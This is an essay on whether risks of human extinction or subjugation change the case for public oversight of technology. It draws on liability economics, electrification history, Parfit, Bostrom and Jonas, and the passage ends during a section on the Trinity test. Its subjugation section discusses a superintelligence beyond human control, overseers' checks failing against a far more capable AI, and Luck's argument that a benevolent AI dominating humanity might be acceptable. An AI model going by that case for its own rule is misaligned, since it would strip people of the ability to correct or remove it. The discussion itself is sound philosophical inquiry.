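# Do risks of human extinction or subjugation change the case for public oversight of technology?

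## The usual grounds for public oversight of technology

Public oversight of technology is the control of a technology by bodies that answer to the public, through licences, reviews, bans or courts. Most countries exercise it over medicines, aircraft, buildings and power stations. The usual reasons for it concern ordinary risks, which even at their worst leave a society able to learn, compensate and change its rules. A new drug that may harm its users is one example, because doctors can report the injuries, patients can sue and a regulator can withdraw the drug. A machine that may end humanity carries an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of what humanity could become. Some people argue that the machine differs in kind from the drug, so it calls for different reasons and rules, not just the same ones with more weight. They say the same of a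 technology that could bring about subjugation, a lasting condition in which humans live at the discretion of another kind of being and cannot remove its power. In their view, no person, company or state may release either kind of technology on its own judgement. Testing that claim requires knowing why and how societies control ordinary technologies.

### Harm, hidden costs and buyers who cannot judge

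Liberal arguments for control usually start from harm to people who did not agree to it. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may compel a person against his will only to prevent harm to others, not for his own good. He may still be free to act in ways that affect other people if they have given their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". A patient who takes an experimental drug after an honest account of its dangers has given this consent, but a neighbour who drinks water polluted by the drug factory has not.

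Harm need not have happened yet to justify oversight. For Mill, "a definite risk of damage" to an individual or to the public is enough to move a case from the province of liberty to that of morality or law. He distinguished this from "merely contingent" injury, which a person does to society without breaching any specific duty or perceptibly hurting anyone else in particular. Mill, who had drinkers and spendthrifts in mind, thought society should tolerate such injury because it can bear the inconvenience. That reason does not apply to an untested technology whose dangers society could not bear, even if someone who wants to release it calls those dangers merely contingent.

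A risk to others can justify control, but does not always. In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill pointed out that whoever wins a competitive examination harms the losers, yet nobody thinks the law should intervene. He also treated trade as a social act within society's jurisdiction, and based the case for free trade on its results. A company that sells a dangerous product therefore has to show that control would do more harm than good, or would wrong the buyers, and cannot simply appeal to personal liberty. Mill took the possible wrong to buyers seriously when he discussed poisons. He accepted warning labels and a register of purchasers, but objected to requiring a doctor's certificate in every case, because this would make poisons expensive, and sometimes impossible, to get for legitimate uses. He warned that the power to prevent offences is far more open to abuse than the power to punish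 them, because almost any freedom makes some offence easier.

Economists add a reason that does not depend on rights, which is that makers often do not bear the full cost of what they make. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of accident law, gives the example of a factory whose smoke does $1,000 of damage to its neighbours and which could prevent the damage with a $100 scrubber. If the factory has no legal obligation, it saves $100 by not installing the scrubber and the neighbours lose $1,000. The neighbours could in theory pay the factory to install it, but such bargains fail when there are many victims, when they cannot tell in advance who will injure them, or when they do not know that they face a risk. Some carcinogens have no smell or colour, so the people breathing them cannot detect them, but a public agency may be able to. Buyers are often unaware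 of risks too, which is why Mill accepted warning labels on poisons, since nobody can wish not to know that a bottle contains poison.

### Liability after harm and regulation before it

Societies mostly act on these grounds through liability, which makes injurers pay after harm occurs, and regulation, which sets conditions beforehand. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations that determine which works better: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the parties could pay for the harm in full, whether anyone would sue them, and how much each system costs to run.

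A small model shows how the first three interact. Suppose that a firm spends x on precautions, that p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and that h is the harm an accident does. Society does best when the firm minimises

x + p(x)h

If the firm must pay for all the harm it causes, this sum is also the firm's own expected cost, and it will choose the right level of care without instruction. The state need not know how the factory works or what its safety equipment costs. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, then gives the firm limited assets, y, and the victims only a probability, q, of bringing a suit. The firm now minimises

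x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. Whenever the harm exceeds the assets, or a suit is uncertain, the firm takes too little care. Take a firm worth $100,000 whose plant has a 1% chance of releasing pollution that does $1 million of damage. The expected harm is $10,000, but even if a suit is certain the firm expects to lose only $1,000. Harm beyond its assets adds nothing to its caution. A company that would go bankrupt after killing a hundred people has no further financial reason to avoid killing a million.

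Regulation avoids this problem, but the regulator in Shavell's model cannot see how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard to suit the average. Safe firms then spend too much on precautions and dangerous ones too little. The best arrangement is usually a moderate standard combined with liability, which pushes the more dangerous firms to do more than the standard requires. Where the threat of lawsuits is too weak to do that, regulation alone works as well as the combination. Regulation has another advantage if the authorities know something about the hazard that the firms underestimate. Shavell thought that practice broadly follows this logic, with liability governing the typical accident and regulation governing serious hazards to health and the environment.

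The usual grounds for public oversight already support regulating a technology before it causes harm if the possible damage exceeds the injurer's assets or victims could not trace the harm to its source. The need for prior regulation is therefore not enough to show that existential risks call for a new kind of rule.

### How electricity came under control

More commonly, accidents come first and rules later, as happened with early electric lighting in the United States. In May 1881 Thomas Edison assured New York's fire insurers that his lighting system was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire". By the end of the year there had been at least 23 electrical fires in New England, according to *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician*, a trade handbook. That October the insurers adopted the New York Board of Fire Underwriters' *Standard for Electric Light Wires,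 Lamps, etc*, a short list of requirements for the thickness, insulation and fastening of wires that was "subject to future additions".

Making the wires over the streets safe took longer. Hanging wires from poles cost the companies much less than burying them, but it endangered the people below. An online history of New York's blizzard of 1888 from the City University of New York (CUNY) describes live wires that snapped under wind and ice and lashed across whole blocks. From 1884 the city passed ordinances to put the wires underground, but each time businessmen such as Jay Gould, head of the telegraph company Western Union, won an injunction against enforcement. Even after the blizzard brought down poles all over the city in March 1888, the companies resisted, and one threatened to leave New York if it had to bury its lines.

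On October 11, 1889, a Western Union lineman named John Feeks died in the wires above a lunchtime crowd, days after another lineman's death. His body hung there for more than an hour. The mayor ordered the high-voltage street lamps off, and more than a thousand lights went dark three days after the accident, according to the historian Jill Jonnes in *New York City's First Blackout* (2004). The courts refused to grant further injunctions, CUNY reports, and the poles came down over the next few years. The deaths made the public and the judges less willing to tolerate the danger, though engineers learned little from them, since Edison had run his own lines underground since 1882.

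National electrical rules in the United States grew out of the insurance trade. According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, William Merrill, an engineer who had inspected the electrical installations at the Chicago world's fair of 1893, opened a testing laboratory the next year with money from two insurers' associations and $350 of equipment. It became Underwriters Laboratories. In March 1896, insurers, manufacturers, and telegraph and lighting companies met in New York to agree on a single code. The minutes of this National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules show that the president of the lighting companies' association warned, "We cannot make a rule today that will last for twenty years." He wanted a standing committee with power to amend the rules. The conference sent a draft to more than 1,200 people in the United States and Europe, according to the website PASS, and the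 National Electrical Code followed in 1897. The insurers and companies who wrote it did not answer to the public, but it became an instrument of public oversight as governments adopted it. All 50 states now have, according to the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which publishes it. The country continues to revise the code and accepts that electricity will still cause some deaths. IAEI Magazine (2018) cites NFPA figures of more than 61,000 electrical fires a year in the United States between 2010 and 2014, with an average of 432 deaths a year.

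This method worked because New York met certain conditions. Each accident left survivors who could collect damages, investigate the cause and change the law, which would be impossible if a technology killed everyone. The failures were visible and limited to a street or a building, so the city could withstand one while it debated how to prevent the next. The wires belonged to identifiable companies with assets and city franchises, so there was someone to sue, insure or give orders to. The city also had time, since sixteen years passed between the insurers' first rules and the national code.

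### Two default rules

Societies need a rule for technologies whose dangers are not yet known. Permissionless innovation, a phrase that the American policy analyst Adam Thierer did much to popularise, allows a technology until someone shows that it is harmful. The precautionary principle reverses the burden of proof, restraining a technology until someone shows that it is safe. Some versions of the principle are milder. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, holds only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against damage that may be serious or irreversible.

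The record of the last two centuries favours permitting new technologies. In *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, a chapter for the British government's chief scientific adviser, Beckstead and Ord (2014) note that average income in the United Kingdom rose more than sevenfold in 150 years and that life expectancy doubled from about 40 to 80. They credit technology with a large part of these gains. The figures already reflect the deaths caused by new machines and chemicals. The chapter acknowledges that good regulation may have helped, so the record does not show that permission alone produced the gains.

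Critics of permissionless innovation object that it requires people to be injured before there is evidence of harm, and that those who must prove the harm often know less about the technology than its maker. New York's lighting companies operated under something close to this rule for most of the 1880s, even though everyone could see the wires falling. Beckstead and Ord object more narrowly. They accept that the rule has worked in the past, but argue that it cannot extend to existential risks because no society can learn to manage them by trial and error.

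Critics make the opposite complaint about the precautionary principle. They object that nobody can prove a new technology is safe before anyone has used it, and that people die when a technology that would have saved them is delayed. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a strong version of the principle, applied consistently, would forbid every course of action, since both regulation and inaction carry risks. Drug law shows how far a society can take precaution without this paralysis. Most countries require evidence of safety before a company may sell a medicine, but the company gets that evidence by giving the drug to volunteers, a few at first and then more. Regulators still learn from accidents, but the precautionary rule is workable for drugs because contained trials can keep those accidents small.

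### The argument in steps

The claim that no one may decide alone to release an extinction-level technology is about unilateral release. A release is unilateral when one actor decides to put a technology, organism, signal or piece of knowledge into the world and others bear the risk.

1. A society may control conduct that puts people at a definite risk of harm without their consent.
2. When a technology carries only ordinary risks, a society can often allow it first and correct mistakes afterwards.
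3. Some technologies carry a risk of human extinction or subjugation, and nobody can correct those outcomes afterwards.
4. Such a technology endangers everyone, and no single person, company or state has everyone's consent or any other right to accept the risk for them.
5. Therefore no person, company or state may release such a technology on its own judgement.

People who find this persuasive often treat three conclusions as one. The first is that such technologies need more oversight than others, which follows from the size of the possible harm. Beckstead and Ord reason this way when they write that even an extremely small risk of existential catastrophe can carry an unacceptably large expected harm. A larger h in the accident model supports the same conclusion, so these risks need not differ in kind from others.

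Premise 3 supports requiring oversight before a technology is released, but so does the case of the polluter who could never pay. Drug regulators already review drugs before release.

The claim that no one has a right to release a technology alone is about legitimacy, the right to make a decision that binds or endangers others, rather than about making that decision well. A government could put its own machine through years of expert review and then switch it on against the wishes of every other country. It would have exercised oversight before release but still acted unilaterally. In a case study printed with Beckstead and Ord's chapter, Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh observe that a single nation, or even a wealthy individual, could in principle deploy geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the planet's climate. Even a careful and well-informed deployment would raise the question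 of who had the right to decide.

The conclusion about legitimacy rests mainly on premise 4, which can be challenged. Drivers, airlines and power companies impose small risks of death on strangers every day without asking each of them, and few people deny their right to do so. A defender of the argument has to explain why a small chance of killing everyone is different, or else name a probability below which one actor may go ahead. Premise 3 matters only if some real technology fits it, and people still disagree about whether advanced AI does. Overseers could also do more damage than the technology. Mill allowed that society should leave a person to his own discretion, even where others' interests are at stake, if trying to control him would produce greater evils than it prevented.

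## How the risk of extinction or subjugation could differ from other risks

A driver who might kill a pedestrian and a laboratory that might kill everyone both endanger people without asking them. If the two cases call for different rules, and not just different amounts of caution, they must differ in more than the number of possible victims. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed that extinction would destroy the future as well as the present, that nobody could learn from it or pay compensation for it, and that humanity has an absolute duty not to risk it. For subjugation, they point to the loss of freedom. One way to test these proposals is to compare each outcome with one just short of it, such as a disaster that kills most people but not all. If a remedy works for the smaller disaster but fails for the larger one, there is a threshold between them. If the same reason applies to both and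 is only stronger for the larger one, the difference is one of degree.

### The loss of future generations

Philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives the best-known argument that extinction involves an extra loss. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Today, the 99% war would leave about 80 million survivors. Most people think the step from peace to the 99% war is worse than the step from that war to extinction, since it kills far more people. Parfit thought the second step was much worse. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, so the survivors could still have almost all of human history ahead of them.

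The philosopher Nick Bostrom put a number on this loss in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If the Earth can support a billion people for a billion years, and a life lasts about a century, the number of people still to come is

10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁶

Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives is more than a million for each person alive now. On that estimate, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would save 10⁸ lives on average, a hundred times as many as rescuing a million people. His estimates rise to 10⁵² lives if humanity settles space and minds can run on computers. Multiplying tiny probabilities by vast stakes in this way is controversial.

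Someone can accept the arithmetic without accepting that it marks a threshold. The loss jumps when the last person dies, but a smaller disaster can also destroy the future if the survivors never recover. Suppose the 99% war has a one in a thousand chance of permanently preventing recovery. On Bostrom's lower figure, the war would prevent 10¹³ future lives on average, more than a thousand times the number of people it would kill. Parfit's argument therefore gives a reason to fear many disasters short of extinction, in proportion to the chance that their effects are permanent.

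The size of the loss also depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. A model on the blog of the Uehiro Oxford Institute shows why. Suppose that the risk of extinction is r in every century, that the present century has a value of v, and that each later century is worth v more than the one before. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving it by fr. Surviving it is worth v/r² on average, counting the present century, so the cut is worth

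fr × v/r² = fv/r

If the risk is 20% per century, removing all of this century's danger is worth five times the value of the present century. That is a lot, but far less than a million times. The more dangerous someone thinks the coming centuries are, the less future they can expect to protect. Bostrom's astronomical figures depend on a forecast that the danger will fall, which he expects to happen once humanity has colonies that can survive without the Earth and has few dangerous technologies left to discover.

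Bostrom's maxipok rule of thumb is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that people who care about the long term should not make this their only priority. Focusing only on existential risk would make sense if likely futures were all-or-nothing in value, but people may be able to improve or worsen the long-term future in many other ways. If futures vary widely in value, extinction is a very bad outcome, but there are many other bad ones.

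Other philosophers deny that there is any added loss. Émile Torres imagines two worlds, one with 11 billion people and one with 10 billion. The same catastrophe kills 10 billion people in each, so a billion survive in the first and nobody survives in the second. Parfit's followers think the second catastrophe is far worse. Torres largely shares the opposing view, that extinction is only as bad as the suffering and early deaths it involves, which are the same in both worlds. On this view, people who never come to exist are not deprived of anything, because there is nobody to be deprived. Some contractualists, who hold that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, reach a similar conclusion because they count the objections of people the act affects, and people who are never conceived have none.

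The two sides also disagree about a world in which everyone freely decides not to have children. Torres thinks the resulting extinction need not be bad, whereas the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest conceivable crime. Many people find both answers hard to accept. A middle position appeals to what living people care about. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that much of what people value, from music to scientific research, would lose its point for them if they knew that humanity was about to end. Torres accepts that this knowledge could make a final catastrophe worse for its victims than other catastrophes. Scheffler's argument gives living people a reason to care about humanity's survival even if the interests of the unborn count for nothing, but it does not add 10¹⁶ people to the number of victims.

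The argument from future lives has another weakness when the danger comes from a rival to humanity. Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originates on Earth, not as the species *Homo sapiens*. Machines that killed everyone and then built a flourishing civilisation might count as humanity under that definition, so the future that Parfit wanted to protect could arguably survive the death of every human. Anyone who objects to this outcome on behalf of the people it would kill needs a different argument.

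### No chance to learn from the error

New York could bury its electric wires after they had killed people. Bostrom argues that this reactive approach cannot work for existential risks, because people would have to foresee the danger and make their precautions good enough the first time.

Learning matters because it limits how much harm a dangerous technology can do. Imagine a machine with a 1% chance each year of an accident that kills a thousand people. A society that bans the machine after its first accident loses a thousand people. If the accident kills everyone instead, there is no ban, and the chance that anyone is still alive after 70 years is

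0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.49

The machine would have a perfect safety record throughout those years. That record would be some evidence that the annual risk was lower than people feared, but people could get this evidence only by taking the risk. They also couldn't start with a few volunteers, as drug companies do, if even the smallest trial would expose everyone to the danger.

Every fatal accident is irreversible, but extinction also leaves no one to change the rules afterwards. A collapse that left scattered survivors without courts, laboratories or governments would also end a society's ability to correct itself, and subjugation might too. The threshold that separates these risks from others is the loss of that ability, which may come well before the last death.

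Whether a given technology could cause extinction or subjugation without warning is a question of fact. A dangerous technology may fail in small ways that people can learn from before it fails completely. The case for treating these risks differently is strongest when the first serious failure could also be the last. Even then, it is a case for review before release, which either a public agency or a company's own safety board could carry out. Bostrom adds that few institutions can reliably get things right the first time, and that bad attempts to reduce the risk could create oppressive security bureaucracies and increase the danger.

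### Damages that nobody could pay

Liability is the other ordinary remedy, and Shavell's accident model shows how badly it would fail. Suppose that a firm worth $1 trillion runs a risk of killing all eight billion people alive, and that a court would award $10 million for each death. The harm would be

8 × 10⁹ × $10⁷ = $8 × 10¹⁶

or $80,000 trillion. The firm could pay 1/80,000 of it. If the chance of disaster were 1%, the expected harm would be $800 trillion, but the most the firm could expect to lose is $10 billion.

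Even this overstates the threat of liability, because no victim would be left to sue and no court to hear the case. The probability of a suit, q in Shavell's model, is zero, so the firm has no financial reason to take precautions. Its managers would still want to stay alive, but a manager who weighs only his own life and his family's leaves out almost all of the harm.

The firm would also be unable to compensate for disasters much smaller than extinction, so this is not a clear difference in kind. If it killed a billion people, it would owe $10,000 trillion and could pay one ten-thousandth of that. It would run out of money after 100,000 deaths. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an episode of AXRP, a podcast on research into AI risk, the law professor Gabriel Weil uses the term "practically non-compensable" for extinction, disasters that stop the legal system from working,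 and harms that are too large to insure, such as a million deaths.

In a commentary for LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil argues that with some changes to tort law, the law of civil wrongs, courts could still make firms pay for risks of this size. His main proposal is punitive damages for near misses, in which a firm causes harm that it can pay for but that could have been far worse. If an accident did $10 million of damage but had a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, the expected harm from those possible deaths would be $1 billion at $10 million each. A court could add that sum to the damages while the firm still existed to pay it. According to a notice from Harvard College (2026), Weil was due to present this idea there in February 2026, along with a proposal for compulsory insurance that would increase with the dangerous abilities of a company's AI models. Critics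 doubt that courts could estimate such small probabilities, or that American constitutional law would allow damages on this basis.

A proposal published by Lawfare, a website on law and national security, would instead make the leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them could not cover. This would give the companies a reason to watch each other. It would also make more assets available for damages, but would not make it more likely that anyone could claim them. If everyone were killed, companies worth $20 trillion together could pay only 1/4,000 of the damages, and there would be no court to order the payment.

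Near-miss damages only work if there are near misses, and Weil acknowledged in a blog post for LawAI that his method would not work for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to give any warning. The important distinction is therefore between disasters that smaller harms tend to precede and disasters that come without them. A sudden plague that killed a billion people could belong to the second group, along with extinction. A society that wants precautions against either has to require them in advance, as it already does for polluters who could never pay for the harm they might cause.

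### An absolute duty

Hans Jonas, a German-born American philosopher, thought that weighing harms against benefits was the wrong method for these cases. In his essay *Technology and Responsibility*, he argued that modern technology had made some human actions "qualitatively novel", so older ethics offered no precedent for judging them. People's power to change the world was growing faster than their ability to predict the results. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes the rule he drew from this, that "the existence or essence of man as a whole" must never be gambled on the outcome of an action.

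Jonas opposed gambling with humanity's existence because human beings are the only creatures known to be able to take responsibility for what they do. If they disappeared, responsibility would disappear from the known world with them, and he thought the first duty of responsible beings is to make sure that there continue to be some. This duty, rather than the happiness that extinction would destroy, was his reason. He wanted to protect the essence of humanity as well as its existence, because people who survived but could no longer act responsibly would have lost what made their survival a duty. It also follows from this duty that even a unanimous vote of everyone alive could not authorise the gamble.

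If Jonas is right, the risk of extinction differs in kind from other risks because no benefit can outweigh it. But people cannot avoid running that risk. Some of it is nobody's fault and so does not break Jonas's rule, as in Bostrom's example of a change in the state of empty space that began in a remote galaxy long ago and could destroy the Earth at any moment. Human choices, however, constantly raise or lower the probability of extinction by small amounts. A government that funds vaccine research may slightly increase the chance that a laboratory releases a deadly virus, and a government that refuses to fund it may leave people defenceless against a natural one. A rule against taking any such risk would forbid both funding the research and refusing to fund it.

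A defender of Jonas could limit the rule to risks above a certain size. That would make it usable, but someone would have to choose the threshold and explain why a slightly smaller risk is acceptable, and the rule would no longer be absolute. The defender could instead say that people may risk humanity's existence only to protect it from something worse, never for wealth, knowledge or comfort. The vaccine research might then be allowed, while a new weapon or a profitable machine with the same risk would not. This version still treats risks to humanity's existence as different in kind from other risks, because it restricts which benefits can justify them. Applied strictly, however, it would forbid a treatment that saved millions of lives if the treatment raised the risk of extinction by one in a trillion, and few people would accept that.

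The modified rule still reflects the reason for taking a risk, which the liability sum leaves out. Many people think it is worse for a company to risk everyone's survival for profit than to take the same risk while trying to stop an asteroid. They can think this without believing that every tiny risk is forbidden.

### Living at another's discretion

Unlike extinction, subjugation could leave billions of people alive and comfortable. In 1970, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that once computers had control, people might never get it back, and that if they were lucky, the machines might keep them as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, asks what would be wrong with living under such machines if they were kind.

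Sparrow's answer draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as non-domination. In Pettit's account, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Power is arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to respect the interests of the people it affects, as those people understand them. The holder can dominate others without ever using this power. A slave whose master lets him do as he likes is still a slave, because the master can change his mind at any time. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes Pettit's image of a row of open doors, which make a person free only if there is "no doorkeeper who can close a door" more or less at will.

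On this account, not every government is a master. Governments tax and imprison people, but citizens can challenge their decisions in public and in court, vote them out and, in the last resort, overthrow them. Sparrow regards the ability to overthrow a government as the ultimate check on its power. People under a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive tasks, would lack this check if the machine could defeat any attempt to limit its power. They might be richer and healthier than anyone is today, but only for as long as the machine allowed. They would also have reason to flatter it, as employees flatter a boss who can fire them on a whim.

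Sparrow argues that people would be unfree under a machine able to harm them, even if engineers built it so that it would never want to. They would be safe from domination only if it was unable to act against their interests, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Fixing its motives permanently would also be dangerous, because its idea of human interests might be wrong or might come to differ from what people want. Unlike the victims of extinction, people would still be there to recognise the mistake, but they could not correct it.

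Human beings have dominated one another throughout history, and Pettit allows that domination comes in degrees, so domination alone does not mark a threshold. Subjugation could differ because it would last. Human tyrants grow old, their guards desert them, and the people they rule can learn to organise. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that these remedies depend on rulers and ruled having roughly comparable minds. Institutional reform can end domination that comes from a bad institution, but not domination that comes from a permanent gap in ability.

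Rost uses central banks to show what such a gap would change. Central bankers usually know more about monetary policy than the politicians who oversee them, and their reasoning can be hard to follow. But legislators can question them, compare inflation with the target, and replace them. If one of these checks is weak, another may still work. If a ruler were far more capable than its overseers in every field, the checks would fail together, because they all require the overseers to judge the ruler's conduct for themselves. Rost treats this as a difference in kind, because institutions have always relied on overseers being able to make such judgments.

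That is the best case for a threshold, though it depends on an assumption about the machine. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot follow because they lack the tools from reasoning that no human mind could follow even with complete access to it. If people only lack the tools, better research might restore some of the checks. Several superintelligences with different aims might also restrain one another, although Rost leaves that for separate study. People are fully subjugated only if they have no means of removing the power above them, and a large gap in ability does not by itself prove this.

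### The case for a wiser ruler

Some philosophers doubt that domination by a wise and good ruler would be worth avoiding. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, points out that Sparrow's argument applies equally to God. An all-powerful and perfectly good God could interfere in anyone's choices and nobody could remove him, so a person who accepts the argument should hope that God does not exist. Luck thinks many people, including some nonbelievers, would reject this conclusion.

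He then describes two futures in which people use a friendly superintelligence to transform themselves, become decadent and fearful, and decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In one future the machine cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other it can, and it stops the attack. The second future is clearly better, although the machine dominates humanity. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have while a good ruler can still stop them from doing something terrible. He compares such a ruler to parents, who rightly have power over their children that the children cannot control.

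The example does show that freedom from domination is not the only thing that matters, and Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. But it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to create such a ruler, because Luck simply tells his readers that the machine is good. The people living under it would have to find out for themselves, and Rost explains why they might never be able to. To judge how well a ruler governs, its subjects need a standard of success and a way to tell when the ruler falls short of it. A far superior ruler could influence the results by which they judged it, and might be the only one able to say whether those results measured anything important.

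The comparison with parents fails at the same point. Children usually grow up and leave their parents' control, and in the meantime other adults can notice abuse and remove them from the home. A subjugated humanity would have no prospect of independence and nobody to protect it. The comparison with God fails because nobody has to decide whether to create God, whereas whoever builds a superintelligence chooses a ruler for other people. Superior wisdom does not settle who had the right to make that choice. Luck himself says that he is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler.

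A deeper objection is that Pettit's idea of freedom is wrong. The more familiar view is that people are free as long as nobody actually interferes with them, so a ruler who never interferes does not reduce their freedom. Someone who holds this view can still fear that the ruler will change, but will think humanity is lucky rather than wronged if the ruler treats it kindly. Sparrow's conclusion therefore depends on a premise about the value of independence that some reasonable people do not share.

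### What remains if only people alive today count

Bostrom has since examined how the risks look if future generations are left out. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within a century or so unless medicine changes greatly. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by keeping their risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises average life expectancy when

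(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life instead of 1,360, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom also considers waiting while safety research reduces the risk. For most of the values he tries, the best delay is no more than a few years, but it is longer when the initial risk is very high and research progresses slowly.

The result depends on averaging across outcomes. At a risk just under 97%, everyone would probably die immediately, but the small chance of an enormously long life makes up for that in the average. Someone who values the next 40 years more than a distant 40 years would set a lower limit, and Bostrom's more complicated models allow for such preferences. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the calculation leaves out future generations and ignores what living people want.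 He thinks most people would be appalled by an offer of a thousand years of life in exchange for even a 1% chance that everyone would die. Many of them care about what happens after their deaths. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom replied to similar criticism that he would defend the focus on existing people only as one part of a more complex view, not as the correct view overall.

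The model shows that much of the case for extreme caution depends on counting people who do not yet exist. If only the living count, extinction is still the worst possible disaster for them, but they can weigh its risk against large benefits, as a patient weighs the risk of an operation. Jonas's rule also extends beyond the living, since it concerns a duty to keep humanity in existence rather than the interests of its present members.

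Compensation and correction fail even if only the people alive now matter. A firm that would never have to pay for killing everyone has too little reason to protect them, and they cannot learn from their own deaths. Subjugation would also harm people alive now by depriving them of control over their own lives, provided that independence is worth having for its own sake. All of these problems can arise without extinction. Compensation fails at a much lower number of deaths, and correction fails whenever people lose the power to change course, even if they survive. The permanent loss of that power is therefore the strongest candidate for a difference in kind from other risks.

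Bostrom's comparison with surgery also leaves open who may decide to take the risk. A heart patient accepts the danger only for himself, and others with the same disease can refuse surgery. Whoever launches a superintelligence would impose the risk on eight billion people, including those who had refused it.

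## Two physics experiments that some feared could end the world

At least twice, physicists have gone ahead with an experiment after asking whether it might destroy the Earth. In July 1945 the United States exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert, in what is known as the Trinity test. Half a century later, physicists at Brookhaven, on Long Island, and at CERN, near Geneva, built particle colliders that reached energies no earlier machine had produced. Most of the physicists involved thought the danger was imaginary, but each time a few people had to decide, without an agreed rule, how small a chance of killing everyone was acceptable.

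### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942, when a small group of physicists at Berkeley was planning the atomic bomb, Edward Teller, who later helped to create the hydrogen bomb, raised the possibility that it could set the atmosphere on fire. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they collide hard enough to fuse. An atomic explosion might heat the air enough to start these reactions, and if they then heated the air around them, the fire could spread through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became director of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, worked through the physics and found such a fire incredibly unlikely. At the bomb's test, he worried only that it might fizzle. Bethe described the episode in a 1991 interview that appears in Scientific American's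 *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

The question comes down to an energy budget. A fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air satisfies

energy gained from fusion > energy lost to radiation

Fusion gives its energy first to fast-moving nuclei, which pass some of it to electrons in collisions. Fast electrons emit radiation when they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes instead of heating the surrounding air. If the losses exceed the gains at every temperature, the reaction dies out.

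Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a Los Alamos report of August 1946. Where they lacked measurements, they deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch. Even so, energy losses always exceeded gains, according to the summary reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The margin narrowed at extremely high temperatures, but only bombs much larger than any then under consideration could reach them. In a very large mass of hot air, the electrons would also lose energy to passing light, which would quench the reaction.

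The last page of the report, which the historian Alex Wellerstein quotes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, was less confident. The three physicists allowed for a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some more complicated way. They added that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through its shock and radioactivity. Because their argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis, they thought further work was highly desirable.

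Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, cites this ending as evidence that the people in charge went ahead without knowing that the test was safe. The report came out 13 months after the explosion, which weakens his case. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier paper in 1943, but Wellerstein has not seen it and is unsure how closely the reasoning before the test matched the later version. But Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risks had been greater at the first test than they would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had to extrapolate further from known facts. Wellerstein suspects that Teller overstated the earlier doubt to make his new certainty more impressive.

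On the evening before the test, Enrico Fermi jokingly offered bets on whether the bomb would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. The flash was so bright and long that James Conant, one of the project's overseers, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire. Conant's reaction shows that at least one senior official had not entirely dismissed the possibility of a catastrophe, though neither story shows that anyone expected one.

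The people building the bomb assessed the danger themselves, and the project's secrecy kept everyone else out. A reader's comment on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog reports that Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, found no evidence that the scientists ever raised the matter with civilian leaders. Public discussion began only after the bombs fell on Japan. Bethe (1946) responded to it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. According to *Time*, he also told a Senate committee that igniting the air or the sea seemed extremely unlikely.

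Before an underwater test in 1946, the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that the case for running even the slightest risk of setting the sea on fire looked weak to an outsider. He did not expect this to happen, but he feared that the public would turn against science if it learned that physicists had relied on a flimsy argument.

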